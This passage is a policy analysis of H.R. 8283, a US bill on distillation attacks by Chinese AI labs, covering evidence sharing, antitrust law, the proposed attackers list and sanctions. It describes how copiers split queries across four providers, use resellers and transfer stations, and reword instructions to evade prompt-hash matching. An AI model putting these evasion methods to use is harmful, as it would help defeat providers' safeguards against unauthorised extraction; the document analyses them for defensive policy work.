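The claim also matters less for recent months than for earlier ones. Anthropic published its accusations in February 2026, and by April the Chinese embassy was answering questions about them, so the government certainly knew of the allegations by then, even if it believed the companies' denials. Awareness in late 2024 would be more significant, but the agencies' phrase doesn't specify when the government knew or which part of it did.

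### The House committees' report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation on 20 November. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

The committees mainly investigated why American companies use Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. Those companies can explain why they chose a Chinese model and what they use it for, but their files are unlikely to show who was behind false accounts at Anthropic. For the copying itself, the committees cite federal investigations and draw on the September advisory. They also consulted AI developers, received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may have seen better evidence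 than they could publish.

The report contains more on the link between labs and the state. According to the committees, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. The committees also cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". One annex covers Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyber force.

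This is reasonable evidence that the Chinese government wants these companies to succeed and helps fund them, but not that officials ordered or approved the querying. Governments subsidize many companies whose methods they know little about, although a government that wanted the copying to continue would probably also keep funding the companies doing it.

### How many independent sources are there?

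Some of the four official accounts published in less than seven months repeat the same material, so together they provide less evidence than four independent accounts would. The cable named the companies Anthropic had already named. The committees drew on the advisory. The agencies describe MiniMax redirecting its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours and DeepSeek asking for the reasoning behind finished answers, both of which Anthropic had described in its February post. SecureWorld reports that the agencies also pointed to industry disclosures about proxy networks.

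A mistake by Anthropic's investigators could therefore reappear in several government documents. An official should count those documents as one source on any point that originally came from Anthropic.

The agencies seem to have had other sources. StepFun isn't among the seven labs in Anthropic's September report, and the lists include models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agencies describe systems for checking whether a provider has tampered with its answers, and SecureWorld mentions software that strips identifying details from requests. A provider would have trouble detecting either from its own records. These details make it fairly likely that the government has some evidence from inside the companies or from people who worked with them.

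The public record strongly supports the claim that several Chinese labs collected American models' outputs through forbidden routes. Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies all describe this, and their accounts mostly agree. The Chinese replies have mainly attacked the accusers' motives and lack of proof. The evidence that particular outputs were used to train particular models is weaker, as with Kimi K3. The evidence that the Chinese government directed the copying is weaker still, and the agencies haven't tried to make that case.

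### Russia

The bill treats Russia as a country of concern alongside China, but the public accusations are almost entirely about China. All six companies in the advisory are Chinese, as are the three in the cable, and the House committees investigated Chinese models. Kratsios's April memo describes the foreign entities as "principally based in China", which allows that some may be based elsewhere.

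The main exception to the focus on China is OpenAI's February memo to the select committee, which linked some of the distillation the company had seen to Russia. The memo gives officials much less to act on than the material on China does. To list a Russian company, they would have to start with the provider's records and establish each link themselves.

They would also have to be careful about location. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia, so a programmer in Kazan who just wants help with his code has to hide where he is, as a copier would. A Russian network address could also belong to a server rented by someone in another country.

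## Sharing evidence among companies and with the government

A provider can group suspicious accounts only within its own records. A copier who knows this can split the queries among several American models so that no single provider sees enough to worry about.

### A campaign split four ways

Suppose the Shenzhen company wants worked solutions to another 48,000 programming problems and splits them evenly among four providers' models. Each provider receives 12,000 problems over the same weekend, all with the same instruction to show full working.

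| Provider | How the problems arrive | What the provider sees | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Directly, from ten accounts | 12,000 similar problems | A software firm is evaluating the model |
| B | Through a cloud platform | One business customer with a large batch job; the cloud company holds the billing details | The customer is processing a backlog |
| C | Through an aggregator | Slightly more traffic from a customer that already sends millions of requests | Normal growth |
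| D | Through a transfer station | 400 accounts sending 30 problems each | Programmers are working at the weekend |

Anyone who could compare the four sets of records would find the same instruction in all of them, but no problem appearing twice. An honest firm choosing between four models would send each of them the same questions to compare their scores. The Shenzhen company sends different ones because it wants as many distinct training examples as possible. This difference wouldn't identify every copier, since one who wanted to keep the best of four answers would also send the same questions to all four models.

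Bans are also less effective when providers don share evidence with each other. If Provider A closes the company's ten accounts, the company can send the remaining problems to Provider B, which sees only an existing customer sending more queries than before.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, testified that the information needed to counter distillation "is distributed amongst a wide array of industry actors", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called for more sharing.

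### What the bill provides

H.R. 8283 would have the Commerce Department set up a channel through which owners of closed-source models could report attacks and account sellers "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially". Under the version introduced in the U.S. House in April, owners would send this evidence to Commerce, but the State Department would decide who had carried out an attack. The version Huizenga offered in June gives both jobs to Commerce, so owners would send their evidence directly to the department that makes that decision.

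Commerce could use the channel to solve the four-provider problem. If all four reported their weekend traffic, an analyst there could spot the shared instruction without the companies speaking to each other. But the bill doesn't require Commerce to tell them what it finds. Just Security presumes that information would flow both ways in practice, and the White House promised in its April memo to warn companies about the tactics and actors involved. The bill also sets no deadline for opening the channel, so officials might have to finish the first assessment, due 180 days after enactment, before the channel exists.

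Only model owners may use the reporting channel. An aggregator or cloud company without enough rights over a model to count as an owner would have to report another way, even though it may be the only company that knows who the customer is.

During the assessment, Commerce would also have to consult owners that have been attacked (if they are willing), other companies, academic experts and industry groups. They would help identify patterns of attack, defenses against them and ways to recognize account sellers. The bill doesn't give the academics a right to see any evidence, so Commerce could meet its duty to consult them by asking for their general views.

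Within 210 days of enactment, Commerce would have to publish advice on detecting, preventing and responding to attacks. Small providers would probably benefit most, because they can't afford a team of investigators. Copiers could read the advice too, so Commerce would need to leave out exact thresholds.

None of these provisions deals with companies sharing evidence with each other.

### Why companies hesitate to share

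Antitrust law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and a conversation about suspicious accounts could easily turn to prices or each company's spare computing capacity. It could also lead all three to refuse to serve the same customer, which might look like a boycott.

Narrow security information, such as the signature of a fraudulent account network, is much less risky to share. According to Just Security, sharing it would probably survive the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an arrangement's harm to competition against its benefits. But a lawyer has to do that analysis case by case, while copiers can replace accounts within minutes. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says the companies also worry about foreign regulators, whom an American exemption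 wouldn't bind.

The companies share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 and which now includes Amazon and Meta. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum to exchange information that helps detect distillation. Meserole's testimony suggests that this exchange was still limited. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it.

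The Forum's membership also has gaps. SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, isn't a member, though the agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled. No startups are members either, which probably leaves out most aggregators.

The Just Security article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries, as well as antitrust concerns, may keep the companies from cooperating. People at the Law Reform Institute wrote the article, and the institute advised the sponsors of a bill that would relax the antitrust rules. Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from such a bill. Still, American companies had the same antitrust fears about sharing evidence of hacking, and the government took those fears seriously enough to act twice.

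### The precedents of 2014 and 2015

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that antitrust law is not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". According to FDD (2026), a national security think tank, the statement made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices. It also couldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing or states from enforcing their own laws.

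Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes.

The 2015 act probably doesn't cover most distillation. A provider could argue that stolen API keys are an ordinary cyber threat, but the act excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, so it wouldn't cover someone who trained a model on answers from their own honestly registered consumer account.

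The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies to repeat the first step by jointly stating that narrowly tailored cooperation against distillation doesn't raise antitrust concerns. It wants Congress to then pass a statutory exemption, which could go into H.R. 8283.

### Where guidance and renewal stand

The agencies don't appear to have issued that guidance as of early December 2026. In late 2024 they withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, and they have not replaced them. In February 2026 they asked for comments on what new guidance should cover, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, was among those that asked for safe harbors for AI safety and cybersecurity. In mid-November, most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S.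 Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still hoping for guidance on AI safety cooperation.

Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its view of a specific plan. The process often takes months, which is too slow for sharing evidence about a single batch of accounts but might be acceptable for a standing arrangement, such as a shared database with fixed rules about what goes in.

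The 2015 act is in force until 11 December. It was due to expire at the end of September, but Congress extended it in a stopgap funding bill. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) noted that the act had already lapsed twice. Business groups want Congress to renew it through 2035 in the annual defense bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

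### The proposed antitrust exemption

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which a bipartisan group introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would exempt sharing information about AI security risks. It covers the risk that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity under their control, will distill an American model in a way that significantly threatens national security. Because the bill refers to the *potential* for such distillation, companies probably wouldn't have to prove who was behind a group of accounts before discussing those accounts.

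Three conversations between Providers A and B show how far the exemption goes.

- A tells B that one payment card opened 60 accounts, all using the same instruction. The exemption should cover this if both companies act in good faith and exclusively for security.
- A adds that the customer pays $90,000 a month after a 30% discount. The bill doesn't protect exchanges of price information.
- A and B agree that neither will serve the customer. The information-sharing exemption doesn't permit boycotts. The companies might be able to use another part of the bill, which covers agreements to limit a model's use, but they would have to notify the Justice Department first.

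The bill puts the burden of proof on the companies. Anyone who received information would need internal controls to keep it from teams such as sales. The Justice Department could still seek an injunction if the cooperation was likely to make the security risks worse overall.

These safeguards are fairly strong, but the bill would also let companies agree to delay new models, which is much more controversial and may hold the bill back. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was responding to calls for a coordinated slowdown, not to sharing evidence of distillation, which the White House has promised to make easier. Congress could pass only the part of the bill on sharing information.

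### What sharing can cost

Voluntary reporting lets a provider act on its mixed incentives without lying. It can report a foreign rival but not a foreign customer that does the same thing and spends $5 million a year. It can also send Commerce only the accounts that fit its theory.

When companies share evidence, one source can also look like several, as with the official accounts that repeat Anthropic's findings. If Provider A wrongly links some user accounts to a laboratory in Hangzhou and tells the other three providers, Commerce may receive four reports naming the laboratory. Each report should therefore state who first made the link and on what evidence.

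Sharing bans can also harm innocent customers. If each of four providers bans 0.1% of its innocent customers, independently of the others, an innocent firm that uses all four has about a 0.4% chance of losing at least one of them (1 − 0.999⁴). If the providers automatically copy each other's bans, the firm has the same 0.4% chance of losing all four. A provider should treat a competitor's warning as a reason to review an account, not to close it.

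Companies wouldn't report much without confidentiality, but it makes these errors harder to find. Under H.R. 8283, Commerce couldn't publish an owner's confidential information in the list or the guidance without that owner's permission. An owner could let Commerce release only the evidence most damaging to the accused company, and neither that company nor an independent researcher would know what was missing.

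The customers whose prompts are in the records have no such veto. Some never chose to use an American model, like the engineer whose passwords reached Anthropic through a Chinese chatbot. The bill doesn't require owners to remove such material before sending records to Commerce, or limit what the government may do with it. Federal privacy law restricts what some communications services may voluntarily give the government, but it is unsettled whether an AI provider counts as one. The law also has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property.

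### Sharing indicators instead of prompts

Providers can often help each other without sharing what customers wrote. Just Security quotes CNAS's list of useful indicators: account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns and hashed prompts.

A hash is a fixed-length string that a program calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same string, but there is no practical way to recover the text from the string. Two providers can therefore compare hashes to see whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other the prompt.

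If the four providers hashed whole prompts, they would find no matches among the Shenzhen company's 48,000 problems, because every problem is different. The honest firm testing four models on the same problems would match every time. The providers would need to hash the repeated instruction separately from the problem. Matching instructions with different problems would then point towards copying, while matching problems would suggest an evaluation. A copier could avoid matches by having a program reword the instruction for each request, since changing even a comma produces a completely different hash.

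Hashing also protects short prompts poorly, because they are much easier to guess than long ones. A provider that suspected a law firm of asking about a particular merger could write out a few hundred likely questions, hash them, and look for a match.

Other indicators, such as network addresses and payment details, can identify people. The 2015 act requires companies, before sharing a threat indicator, to remove personal information that they know isn't directly related to the threat. This is a sensible minimum rule, and H.R. 8283 could adopt it in one sentence.

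Indicators alone won't prove the purpose of the querying, so someone will eventually have to read some prompts, preferably someone who doesn't work for the company making the accusation. Commerce could give an independent reviewer 100 accounts that a provider had flagged and 100 heavily used accounts it had cleared, with the labels and customers' names removed, and ask her to sort them into the two groups. If she couldn't, officials should be reluctant to rely on the provider's flags. She would need to choose the accounts at random herself, because the provider could otherwise pick ones that were easy to tell apart. The bill's consultation with academic experts would allow such a review but doesn't require it.

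## From a finding to a public list and sanctions

H.R. 8283 gives officials about seven months to turn their evidence into findings and a first decision on penalties. To see how the dates fall, suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027. (Congress is very unlikely to act that quickly, but a reintroduced bill could keep the same deadlines.)

| Due date | Step | Introduced text | June text |
|---|---|---|---|
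| 30 June 2027 (180 days) | Assessment of attackers and account providers | State | Commerce |
| 30 July 2027 (210 days) | Report to Congress | Commerce | Commerce |
| 30 July 2027 | Public guidance on detection and prevention | Commerce | Commerce |
| 30 July 2027 | Vote on the Entity List | End-User Review Committee | Same |
| Yearly for three years | Updated reports to Congress | Commerce | Commerce |
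| None | Public list of attackers | State | Commerce |
| None | Blocking of property | President, through State | President |

Under the introduced text, State would make the findings, but Commerce would have to explain them to Congress. Huizenga's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026) gave both jobs to Commerce in April, and the June text keeps that change.

The department in charge has to coordinate with the other agencies on the Operating Committee for Export Policy, whose members are Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, but it doesn't need their agreement. Commerce could therefore name a company over State's objections, and State would have to handle the diplomatic response.

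### The public list

The AI Model Extraction Attackers List would name individuals and entities that officials identify as having "conducted or directed" attacks "in the past year". It could include the engineer who wrote the Shenzhen company's collection software, even if he only followed his manager's instructions. It wouldn't include the reseller who supplied the accounts, unless he also conducted or directed an attack.

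The one-year limit could leave out many of the companies the sponsors have in mind. If officials finish the first assessment on 30 June 2027, it can cover only querying since 30 June 2026. That excludes the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 and the one it attributed to Xiaomi, which ran in March and April. DeepSeek's 14 days of querying in July 2026 would count. But if officials finished five weeks late, every campaign Anthropic gave dates for in its September report would be too old. Some of these labs have probably kept querying since then, but officials would need newer evidence to list them.

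Officials would publish the list online "for up to 5 years". The phrase could mean the whole list ends after five years, or each name stays up for at most that long. Either way, a company that stopped copying in 2027 could still be on the list in 2031. The bill doesn't specify what officials should do about a company that stops copying or turns out to be innocent.

### The Entity List vote

The Entity List has more direct consequences, because Commerce usually applies a "presumption of denial" when an exporter asks for a license to supply a listed company. US export rules also cover many foreign-made products that contain American technology, so a listing can affect suppliers outside the United States.

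The End-User Review Committee already decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Its existing rules allow it to add a company by majority vote, and the bill keeps that threshold.

The committee would also have to consider affiliates, which the bill defines by ownership of 50% or more "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly". Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 30% of a data-center firm in Malaysia, and its wholly owned subsidiary owns another 20%. The stakes add up to 50%, so the firm would be an affiliate. It is less clear whether officials could combine the stakes of two different attackers.

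Affiliates matter because a listed company can carry on through a new subsidiary. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research by the risk intelligence firm Kharon, which found that some listed Chinese technology companies had set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. Commerce wrote a rule that automatically extends restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. Under H.R. 8283, the committee would have to vote on affiliates even if that rule weren't in force. A subsidiary that opened after the vote would still not be covered until somebody noticed it.

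### A gap in the required vote

The bill doesn't seem to require a vote on the companies in the first assessment. The committee is to consider entities that attacked or facilitated attacks "after the date of the completion of the assessment" and that officials identify through later, routine assessments. But the power to block property covers entities of concern from the first and later assessments.

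The table shows how this could affect the Shenzhen company, depending on when it collected its 3 million answers, if officials finish the first assessment on 30 June 2027.

| When the company attacked | On the public list? | Required Entity List vote? | Could the President block its property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2026 | No, more than a year old | No | Yes |
| April and May 2027 | Yes | No | Yes |
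| Early July 2027 | Yes, once identified | Yes, if identified by 30 July | Yes |
| September 2027 | Yes, once identified | Unclear | Yes |

The vote is due 30 days after the assessment. Officials would rarely be able to detect a new attack, trace it to a company and hold the vote in that time, so the committee could reach its deadline with no company to vote on. The September case is unclear because the bill sets one deadline and doesn't say whether the committee must vote again after each routine assessment.

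The sponsors more likely made a drafting mistake than meant the first assessment as a warning, with the Entity List reserved for companies that continued afterward. A month is very little time for such a warning, and the bill lets the President block property, the harsher penalty, without any warning. FDD Action, which supports the bill, also describes attackers in general as eligible for the Entity List.

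Despite the mistake, the committee can still add companies under its existing powers at any time. But the mistake would remove the pressure on the committee to decide, which is most of what this part of the bill adds. Congress could fix it by using the same cross-references as in the blocking provision and requiring a vote within, say, 60 days of each identification. IAPS' proposal to use the phrase "entities of concern" here wouldn't solve the problem, because it leaves the timing unchanged.

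### Blocking property

If the President blocked the Shenzhen company's property under IEEPA, American banks would have to freeze its accounts, and Americans could no longer do business with it. Anyone who broke the rules could face a civil fine of more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation could lead to up to 20 years in prison.

The bill makes exceptions for food, medicine, medical devices and humanitarian aid, and for US intelligence, law enforcement and national security work. Another exception lets foreigners enter the United States when the United Nations headquarters agreement requires it. This exception seems to have no effect, because the bill doesn't bar anyone from entering. The drafters probably copied it from another sanctions bill.

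IEEPA normally requires the President to declare a national emergency over a foreign threat before he uses it. Some sanctions laws waive that requirement, but H.R. 8283 doesn't, so he would probably have to declare one or rely on an existing one. Since he can already do either, this part of the bill adds less power than it seems to.

The groups that face each penalty don't match, either. An independent reseller in Vietnam who supplied accounts for a new attack could go on the Entity List, but the President couldn't block his property under the bill, because he isn't an entity of concern.

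### How much proof officials need

Officials must "determine" which entities carried out attacks, but the bill sets no standard of evidence for the assessment or the public list.

In the invented case, investigators were 68% sure that the Shenzhen company received the replies. That would meet the "more likely than not" standard used in most American civil lawsuits, but it would probably fail a "clear and convincing" standard. Nothing in the bill would prevent officials from naming 20 companies with 68% confidence in each, even though they should expect about six of those findings to be wrong.

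To add a company to the Entity List, officials currently need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is low, and Just Security argues that the public evidence against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets it.

The standard can require very little, as a recent case shows. On 23 November 2026, Commerce filed a rule adding seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to forbidden users, without stating that any of them had done so. Officials could similarly list an AI lab for the risk that it would distill American models. For H.R. 8283's public list, they would have to find that an attack had happened, but they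 could choose to do so on weaker evidence.

Maldonado worries that the public list would depend on what AI companies tell the government, without independent checks. She wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name, even if the sources remain secret. This would help readers catch the most likely errors. For example, if a summary stated that DeepSeek had copied a model before that model was released, as the September advisory implies, readers would see at once that something was wrong.

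Just Security points out that existing sanctions and Entity List decisions also rest on undisclosed and often classified evidence, and argues that the bill's reports would make the process more open. This is partly right, because the bill requires an unclassified report to Congress. But it also permits a classified annex and doesn't require officials to explain each finding, so they could satisfy it with a general account of distillation and a list of names.

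### How a company could contest a listing

The startup in Oslo that unknowingly trained on Claude's answers might be able to defend itself simply by showing where it got its data. But the bill doesn't require officials to notify a company before publishing its name, so the startup might learn about the accusation from its bank. The bill also doesn't require officials to hold a hearing or consider a request for removal.

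| List or penalty | Standard of proof | How a company can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers List in H.R. 8283 | None stated | No procedure; possibly a lawsuit |
| Entity List | Specific and articulable facts | Written request; removal needs a unanimous vote |
| Blocked property | Usually "reason to believe" | Petition to the Treasury Department, or a lawsuit |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Substantial evidence, if the case reaches court | Request to the Pentagon, or a lawsuit |

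Companies have difficulty getting off the Entity List. A majority of the End-User Review Committee can add a company, but a single agency can prevent its removal. The company can't appeal within Commerce, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rules out most lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging federal agencies. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but foreign companies with little presence in the United States have few constitutional rights.

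Being able to sue can help a company get off a list. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of Chinese military companies, which would have stopped Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi sued under the Administrative Procedure Act. The Pentagon's main evidence was that Xiaomi had invested in 5G and AI, and that its founder had won a Chinese government award. In March a federal judge, Rudolph Contreras, temporarily blocked the restrictions because he thought the evidence was too weak, and in May the Pentagon agreed to remove the company.

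Other companies that challenge their listing in court may not win as Xiaomi did. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and Xiaomi was lucky that the Pentagon's written case was so weak. Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, and the drone maker DJI both challenged their places on a successor list and lost in 2025.

A company on the Attackers List could probably try the same kind of lawsuit, because the bill doesn't amend the 2018 act or include its own ban on lawsuits. The government might reply that the list only publishes names and has no legal effect for a court to review. The company could answer that the finding that put it on the list lets the President freeze its property. It is hard to predict who would win.

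Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring 30 days' notice and a summary of the evidence before publication, then a written decision on any request for removal. Naming a company a month later would do no great harm. Notice makes less sense before officials block property, because the company could move its money, but a quick review afterwards would be fairer than no review.

### Has the government listed anyone for distillation?

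As of early December 2026, no company appears to have been added to the Entity List for distillation. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to use the list against labs implicated in distillation. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that the November additions included a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, but the stated reason was the risk of chip diversion. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military.

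*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that in 2025 an interagency committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies on national security grounds. The Trump administration then held off because it didn't want to increase tensions with Beijing.

H.R. 8283 wouldn't have changed that outcome. It requires the committee to decide whether companies "should be added" to the list, which the committee had already done for DeepSeek, but it doesn't require anyone to carry out the decision. On the day the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283, it also voted 44 to 0 for a separate bill to speed up consideration of Entity List proposals, but the proposal to list DeepSeek was delayed after it had been considered. If Congress wants a vote to list a company to take effect, it could require Commerce to publish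 the listing within a fixed time unless the President explains in writing why not.

### What the government would spend

The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to cost $35 million from 2026 to 2031, or about $7 million a year from 2027. This would pay for the equivalent of five full-time employees and their operating expenses, including online platforms for collecting and sharing evidence. Congress would still have to provide the money.

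Five people could run a reporting channel and write the reports, but they couldn't also investigate every accused lab and reseller in 180 days. CBO may be assuming that intelligence agencies and existing staff would do most of the investigating. If they didn't, officials would have to depend even more on what the AI companies sent them.

CBO expects "very few" additional people and entities to be affected, and thinks the cost to American businesses would be well below $214 million a year, the threshold for a large federal mandate on the private sector. The estimate is plausible if officials mostly target small labs and resellers. It would be much too low if the President blocked Alibaba, the company to which Anthropic attributed the most queries. American investors own Alibaba's shares, and American businesses use its marketplaces to find suppliers.

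CBO also writes that attackers "would be subject to" export controls and sanctions. This overstates the bill, which requires a vote on export controls and leaves sanctions to the President.

### Would listing deter copying?

FDD Action argues that sanctions would make attacks "cost more than they yield". Copying stops paying when

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is what the copier gains, *L* is what it loses if the government penalizes it, and *p* is the chance of that happening. Suppose the Shenzhen company saves $20 million by using the American model's answers and sees a 25% chance of a penalty. The penalty would have to cost it more than $80 million to make copying a bad bet. If it thought the chance was only 5%, because the government had held off before, the penalty would have to cost more than $400 million.

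Being put on the Entity List may hurt a Chinese lab much less than that, because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips. Zhipu's case is discouraging for supporters of the bill, because the company had been on the list for about 17 months when it began the campaign that Anthropic reported in September. SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused, had been on the list since 2019. Neither company was listed for distillation, so they couldn't have expected to get off the list by not distilling Claude. Still, their behavior suggests that being listed didn't make distillation impractical.

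Public accusations don't seem to have deterred improper querying much. Anthropic counted far more requests from DeepSeek and Moonshot in the summer of 2026 than in the campaigns it had made public that February, though some of the increase may reflect better detection. So far there is little reason to expect publicity alone to work, but an official list with a real threat of sanctions might have more effect.

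Blocking a company's property would hurt it more, especially if it has American customers or investors. Just Security argues that the President's freedom to delay sanctions, or withhold them if a lab stops, gives the United States something to bargain with. This is a good argument for optional sanctions only if labs believe the President might use them. Holding off on DeepSeek may have been sensible diplomacy, but it also gave other labs a reason to doubt the threat. Bargaining would also work better if the bill specified how a lab could get off the public list.

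China could also retaliate. Just Security considers Chinese controls on critical minerals the most serious risk, because the United States has very little capacity to separate heavy rare earths itself. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List, then moving to limited sanctions, and blocking whole labs only if they don't change their conduct.

The companies' own defenses may be doing more to prevent copying than any of these threats, because a lab that can't get useful answers has little to gain from trying, whatever the penalty. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Zhipu had missed its planned release date for GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. This evidence is thin, and Zhipu did release a smaller model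 that week, but the delay counts against Just Security's earlier view that technical defenses wouldn't deter Chinese labs.

### Are existing powers enough?

The government could punish distillation without H.R. 8283. Commerce can add companies to the Entity List, and the President can declare an emergency under IEEPA and block property. An executive order on cyber-enabled theft might also cover some of the conduct. The Pentagon can add labs to its list of Chinese military companies if it has evidence of military links, which distillation alone doesn't provide.

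The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 provides sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets, but it isn't clear that a model's outputs are trade secrets. IAPS wants Congress to declare in H.R. 8283 that attackers have engaged in activity connected to such theft. That would make the sanctions easier to use, but it would also connect the Singapore startup that broke a training ban under its own name to trade secret theft. Congress should at least limit the change to attackers who used false credentials or evaded controls.

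Officials have also acted against Chinese labs without singling out those that distill. A Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, among other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The rule probably does more damage than being put on the Entity List would, but it gives labs no reason to stop copying, because it also restricts Chinese labs that have never used Claude.

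The case for the bill therefore depends more on its procedure than on its penalties. The bill would newly require officials to investigate by a deadline, report to Congress, and publish names they might prefer to withhold for diplomatic reasons. These requirements also make the lack of a standard of proof more serious, because publishing names is the one consequence officials can't avoid.

### Who else would pay?

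Penalties on Chinese labs would also burden American businesses. Just Security reports that industry groups are worried about cloud companies, which would have to check whether customers were listed labs, their affiliates, or resellers acting for them.

Users of Chinese open-weight models have a different problem. Suppose the President blocks Moonshot's property after a software company in Denver has built its product on Moonshot's weights. The company downloaded the weights a year ago, runs them on its own servers, and pays Moonshot nothing.

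| What the American business does | If Moonshot is on the Entity List | If the President blocks its property |
|---|---|---|
| Runs weights it has already downloaded | Can generally continue | Unclear without guidance |
| Pays Moonshot for API access | Can generally continue | Must stop |
| Sells Moonshot servers | Needs a license, which Commerce will probably refuse | Must stop |
| Rents computing power to Moonshot | Depends on the service and other export rules | Must stop |

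The first case is unclear because the Denver company uses the weights under a license from Moonshot, and sanctions rules define property broadly enough that a license might count as property. The company could cite a provision of IEEPA that prevents the President from restricting the import of "informational materials". In 2020, courts relied partly on that provision to block restrictions on TikTok. Whether the provision covers model weights is unsettled, and few small companies would want to litigate the question.

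The Treasury Department could solve most of this with a general license, a public permission that anyone can use. The license might allow Americans to keep running weights that a lab had published before the sanctions, as long as they paid the lab nothing. Just Security also recommends wind-down periods, which would give the Denver company time to switch models if it had to.

A general license would also weaken the sanctions, because popular open models help a lab attract customers and staff. But forcing Americans to delete a file they already have would do Moonshot very little direct harm and would hurt the people in Denver much more.
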